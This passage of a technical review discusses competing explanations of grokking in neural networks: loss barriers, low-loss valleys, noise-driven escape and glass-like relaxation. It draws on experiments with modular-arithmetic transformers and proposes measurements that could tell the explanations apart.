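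The loss along a straight line cannot establish this, as the model with two weights shows. Notsawo and colleagues also rescaled the direction separately for different groups of weights, so the line may not pass exactly through the grokked weights. Their curvature measurements fit a valley better. Except during slingshots, the loss curved steeply upward in some directions and was almost flat in others, with no significant downward curvature. They also describe the plateau as crossing a valley of bad solutions, and caution against reading too much into one-dimensional plots.

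The training run traces a path between the two solutions. If training takes small steps and the loss stays low from memorization to generalization, that path is a low-loss one. Musat's simulation is the clearest case. Training loss was zero at every step while test accuracy rose from chance to 100%, so a barrier in the training loss cannot explain the delay in generalization. Runs with slingshots are harder to interpret because each spike in the loss could be the crossing of a barrier.

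A long plateau doesn't require a barrier. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) reports delayed generalization in logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has no separate valleys. When the training examples are close to the threshold at which a flat boundary can separate them from the origin, the loss has almost no gradient in some directions. The model can then stay near a poor solution for an arbitrarily long time before it reaches the best one.

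### Escape through random noise

In ordinary training, each step uses a random batch of examples, and this randomness could push a network over a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no other operation between them. They deliberately trapped the networks in states that are stable against small disturbances, then measured how long they took to escape. The waiting time τ followed

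τ ∝ e^(ΔE/T), with T ∝ η/B

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The exponent is proportional to B, so doubling the batch size squares the exponential factor. A factor of 100 would become 10,000.

The barrier inferred from the waiting times was about 0.15, roughly 50 times the height of the lowest route out. The proposed explanation for the difference is the curvature of the loss and the large number of directions in which the weights can move.

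Curvature can confine a network to part of a path even when the loss along the path is flat. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. Each path runs along a valley in the loss, and the valley's walls become steeper toward the middle of the path. If the curvature is 100 times greater at one point, the valley is only a tenth as wide there at a given height, so randomly moving weights spend less time there. When Di Carlo and colleagues started networks partway along a path and restricted training to it, the networks moved back toward the ends, even where the loss rose in that direction. They moved back faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

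Neither effect explains grokking that happens without random noise. Notsawo's transformers used the whole training set at every step and still generalized late. Full-batch training has no sampling noise to push a trapped network over a barrier. Random noise may still affect the timing of grokking in other runs.

### Low-loss regions for training and test data

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, develop the valley picture by comparing the region of weight space where training loss is low with the region where test loss is low. A memorizing network is only in the first region, and a generalizing network is in both. Grokking happens when the weights enter the first region early and the overlap late. Cross-entropy loss keeps the weights moving in the meantime. In one run, training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 between memorization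 and generalization.

Because the data determine the regions, a different split of the same table can change whether the network groks. Tian and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half the table for addition modulo 97, without weight decay. With a random split, it grokked. They then kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split. The training set was still half the table, but test accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 epochs, in ten runs with different splits and random seeds.

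Since a + b equals b + a, a sum's mirror image adds little new information. They therefore counted the share of sums that appeared in the training set in at least one order. Test accuracy began to recover as they lowered the share of mirror pairs kept together toward 70%, and clear grokking returned at 60%.

| Split | Table used for training | Sums covered in at least one order | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
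| Random | 50% | 75% | Yes |
| Random | 45% | 70% | Yes |
| Random | 40% | 64% | Incomplete |
| 60% of mirror pairs together | 50% | 68% | Yes |
| 70% of mirror pairs together | 50% | 65% | Incomplete |
| All mirror pairs together | 50% | 50% | No |

Both kinds of split went from incomplete to full grokking at about 65–70% coverage, which is good evidence that distinct sums matter more than the number of training examples.

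Keeping mirror pairs together doesn't always prevent grokking. Musat's simulation trained on 70% of the distinct pairs, so no test pair had its mirror image in the training set, and it still generalized. The coverage threshold also depends on how the network is trained. A random 30% of the table covers only 51% of sums, yet Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked on that much data with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay or longer training might therefore have produced grokking with the symmetric split too.

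Tian and colleagues also argue that more data align the two regions. They trained transformers on x^y modulo 1997 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and increased the range of x and y from 97 to 1,997 values. As the range grew, fewer combinations led to memorization without generalization and more led to prompt generalization, but none led to grokking. When they reduced the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at intermediate ranges. The largest ranges were also harder to fit, which by itself reduces the number of memorizing runs.

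Any network that memorizes without generalizing is, by definition, in the training region and outside the test region. Misalignment is therefore a precondition for the plateau, so calling it the cause of grokking explains less than it seems to. The length of the plateau depends on how the weights move through the training region during training, which Tian and colleagues treat as a secondary factor.

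The account also assumes that the training region is connected. Researchers tested this by joining ten pairs of independently trained networks, moving one network's weights toward the other's a layer at a time. Loss on the whole table stayed below 0.0015 along every path, and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. But every point on these paths generalizes, including both ends. A further path joined two networks using only the training data for x^y modulo 97. None of the paths joined a memorizing network to a generalizing one, so the general claim that memorizing weights connect to generalizing weights remains a conjecture.

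### How much space generalizing weights occupy

Searching weight space takes longer when the target region is small. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method records which combinations the weights have visited and pushes the weights away from the most frequent ones. Once the weights visit all combinations equally often, the accumulated push shows the volume of each.

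They applied the method to one-layer transformers on three tasks modulo 67. For x + y and x² + y, which produced grokking, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to weights that generalized, and the volume did not dip between memorizing and generalizing weights. For x³ + xy² + y, which the networks never learned, typical weights with low training loss did not generalize.

Small differences in how far each weight can vary can multiply into an enormous difference in the volume of weight space a solution occupies. In a network with 200,000 weights, 0.1% more room for each one multiplies the volume by 1.001^200,000, or about e^200. A solution's large volume is therefore a poor guide to how quickly training can reach it.

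Zhang and colleagues compare the delay before generalization to the slow relaxation of glass. When a liquid cools quickly, its molecules stop moving freely before they can settle into an orderly arrangement, and the resulting glass relaxes very slowly. In their analogy, a network's training loss corresponds to energy. The loss falls so fast during memorization that the gradients almost vanish, and the weights then take a long time to reach the more common, generalizing arrangements.

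Their sampling-based optimizer supports the idea that the delay comes from how training moves through weight space. A network trained with it generalized on modular addition after about 2,000 steps, with almost no plateau, while the weight norm rose to about 175. When they held the norm at 30 under ordinary training, the delay largely disappeared and the network stayed close to the most common weights for each level of training loss.

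Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking has no barrier, but their estimates cannot exclude one. Two networks with the same training loss and test accuracy may be far apart in weight space, and the method adds their volumes together, so the total could hide a barrier between a particular memorizing solution and the generalizing ones. The volumes also depend on the limits set on the size of the weights, and would be infinite without them.

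*How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the search more explicitly, with the weights moving at random over the zero-loss set from narrow ravines into a wide valley. Each additional training example shrinks the memorizing region, so the theory predicts that the delay falls exponentially as the training set grows. This resembles Power and colleagues' finding that removing 1% of the data raised the time to generalize by 40–50%. However, Notsawo and colleagues described their own generalization times with a power law, which can also fall steeply over a narrow range of training set sizes.

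### Movement on the plateau and swapped weights

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, looked for signs of glass-like behavior in the weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on 70% of the table for x² + y modulo 67. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and approached 0.0001 by the end of training.

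They also compared the length of the path with the distance between its ends. This distance grows in proportion to the path length if the path is straight, but only with the square root of the length if the path is a random walk. After memorization, the path was almost straight. When they copied a network at epoch 100 or 1,000 and added tiny random changes to each copy, the copies stayed nearly identical for a long time.

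Chan and colleagues interpret this as glass-like arrest, but a straight, repeatable path fits drift along a valley better than a random search. The evidence is limited because they measured straightness over 20 epochs of a plateau that lasted thousands, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The random changes were also much smaller than the noise in many ordinary training runs.

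Whenever the path became nearly straight, they randomly picked about 2% of the weights in a layer and swapped their values in pairs. They cancelled a swap only if it raised the training loss above its value before training. Networks trained with Adam and these swaps generalized at about epoch 650, compared with about epoch 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay.

A swap does not change a layer's histogram or norm, so its immediate effect comes entirely from rearranging the weights. Swaps also resemble weight decay, so the result does not necessarily show that the network was stuck and needed random exploration. Averaged over all possible swaps, each weight w becomes 0.98w plus 2% of the layer's mean. If the mean is close to zero, each round of swaps weakens the learned pattern by about 2%, whereas AdamW's decay removed 0.1% per step in the comparison run. The displaced values remain in the layer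 as noise, so the norm does not fall.

Swapping weight values could have shortened the plateau by erasing memorized examples, which would also have restored the gradients. Adding large random noise to the weights similarly sped up generalization, so swapping was not essential. An experiment could separate the effect of exploring weight space from that of erasing memorized examples by comparing swaps with an equal amount of shrinkage and no noise.

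### Movement in one direction

If training drifts along a valley, a few directions might be enough to describe its path. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) saved the attention matrices of transformers every 100 steps and measured how they had moved from their initial values. In modular arithmetic, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in this movement. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu found that one direction accounted for 70–90% on SCAN and Dyck, compared with 15–30% in runs without weight decay, which did not grok.

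Weight decay can produce this contrast without any generalization. If a weight matrix has no gradient, AdamW shrinks it straight toward zero, so all of its movement lies in one direction. With the usual learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, each weight shrinks by 95% in 3,000 steps.

The percentages are also less striking than they look, because even a long random walk in a high-dimensional space has about 61% of its variance along one direction. Xu found that the grokking runs exceeded simulated random walks by 5–20 standard deviations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

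Two of the six modular operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked even with a weight decay of 1. Yet for all six, one direction dominated the weights' movement more than it would in a random walk. One direction was also moderately dominant in the modular arithmetic runs without weight decay. A dominant direction is therefore not a reliable sign of grokking, and the large contrast on SCAN and Dyck may come mostly from weight decay.

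The same two operations gave a clearer result for the statistic from *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, the gap between the second and third strongest directions in a short series of updates. The gap shrank 40-fold on average in the grokking runs, but only 1.5-fold in the six runs that had weight decay and did not grok. It therefore seems to track generalization rather than weight decay alone, although the control group is small.

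The timing of the broader concentration also differs between tasks. On Dyck, the dominant direction's share began to fall at step 600 of a run that grokked at step 2,900, while on SCAN its share kept rising through generalization.

Xu then tested whether a network can generalize using only its main directions. From step 500, the experiment removed every part of the gradient outside 16 directions taken from an earlier run's attention matrices, and none of the 12 networks grokked. Reducing those parts by up to 75%, instead of removing them, delayed grokking by up to 600–800 steps. The same reductions had little effect when the experiment used random directions.

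The main directions of movement were not enough for generalization. But all 16 directions belonged to the attention matrices, so the strictest version of the experiment also stopped the embedding and output weights from learning. Salah and Yevick had already found that a network with frozen embeddings does not grok. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many directions a network needs when all its layers can learn.

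### Measurements that would separate the pictures

All three explanations are consistent with a long plateau in which training loss is low and the weights move little. In each, random noise can shorten the delay, whether by pushing the network over a barrier, speeding up a search or erasing memorized examples. Generalizing solutions occupy a larger volume of weight space, but this doesn't rule out a barrier, since a barrier can surround a large region as well as a small one. Low-loss paths between two generalizing networks also don't show what route a network takes from memorization to generalization.

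The pictures make different predictions for the following measurements:

| Measurement | Barrier | Valley | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss on the easiest path from memorizing to generalizing weights | Rises | Stays low | Stays low |
| Onset in copies of one memorizing network, trained with different random noise | Varies widely | Nearly the same | Varies widely |
| Effect of removing random noise, if the optimizer is stable | Network stays trapped | Little change | Search stops |

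If a network had the same small chance of leaving the memorizing solution at every step, about 28% of copies would generalize in the first third of the average waiting time. If the weights drifted steadily instead, most copies would start to generalize at similar times. Runs from different initial weights cannot distinguish these cases, because their valleys may have different lengths.

Musat's zero-loss path and the networks that grok when trained on full batches both support the idea of a valley, at least for small networks learning modular arithmetic. Chan's nearly identical copies also suggest a valley, but a proper test would expose them to as much noise as ordinary training does. The glass account can also fit these results if relaxation mostly follows a steady direction, but it would then differ little from slow drift.

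The evidence for a connected valley so far comes from single runs. A low-loss path from a memorizing network in one run to a generalizing network in another would extend that evidence, but this measurement is missing. Tian and colleagues' method could search for such a path using only the training data. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because the method might have missed an existing path.
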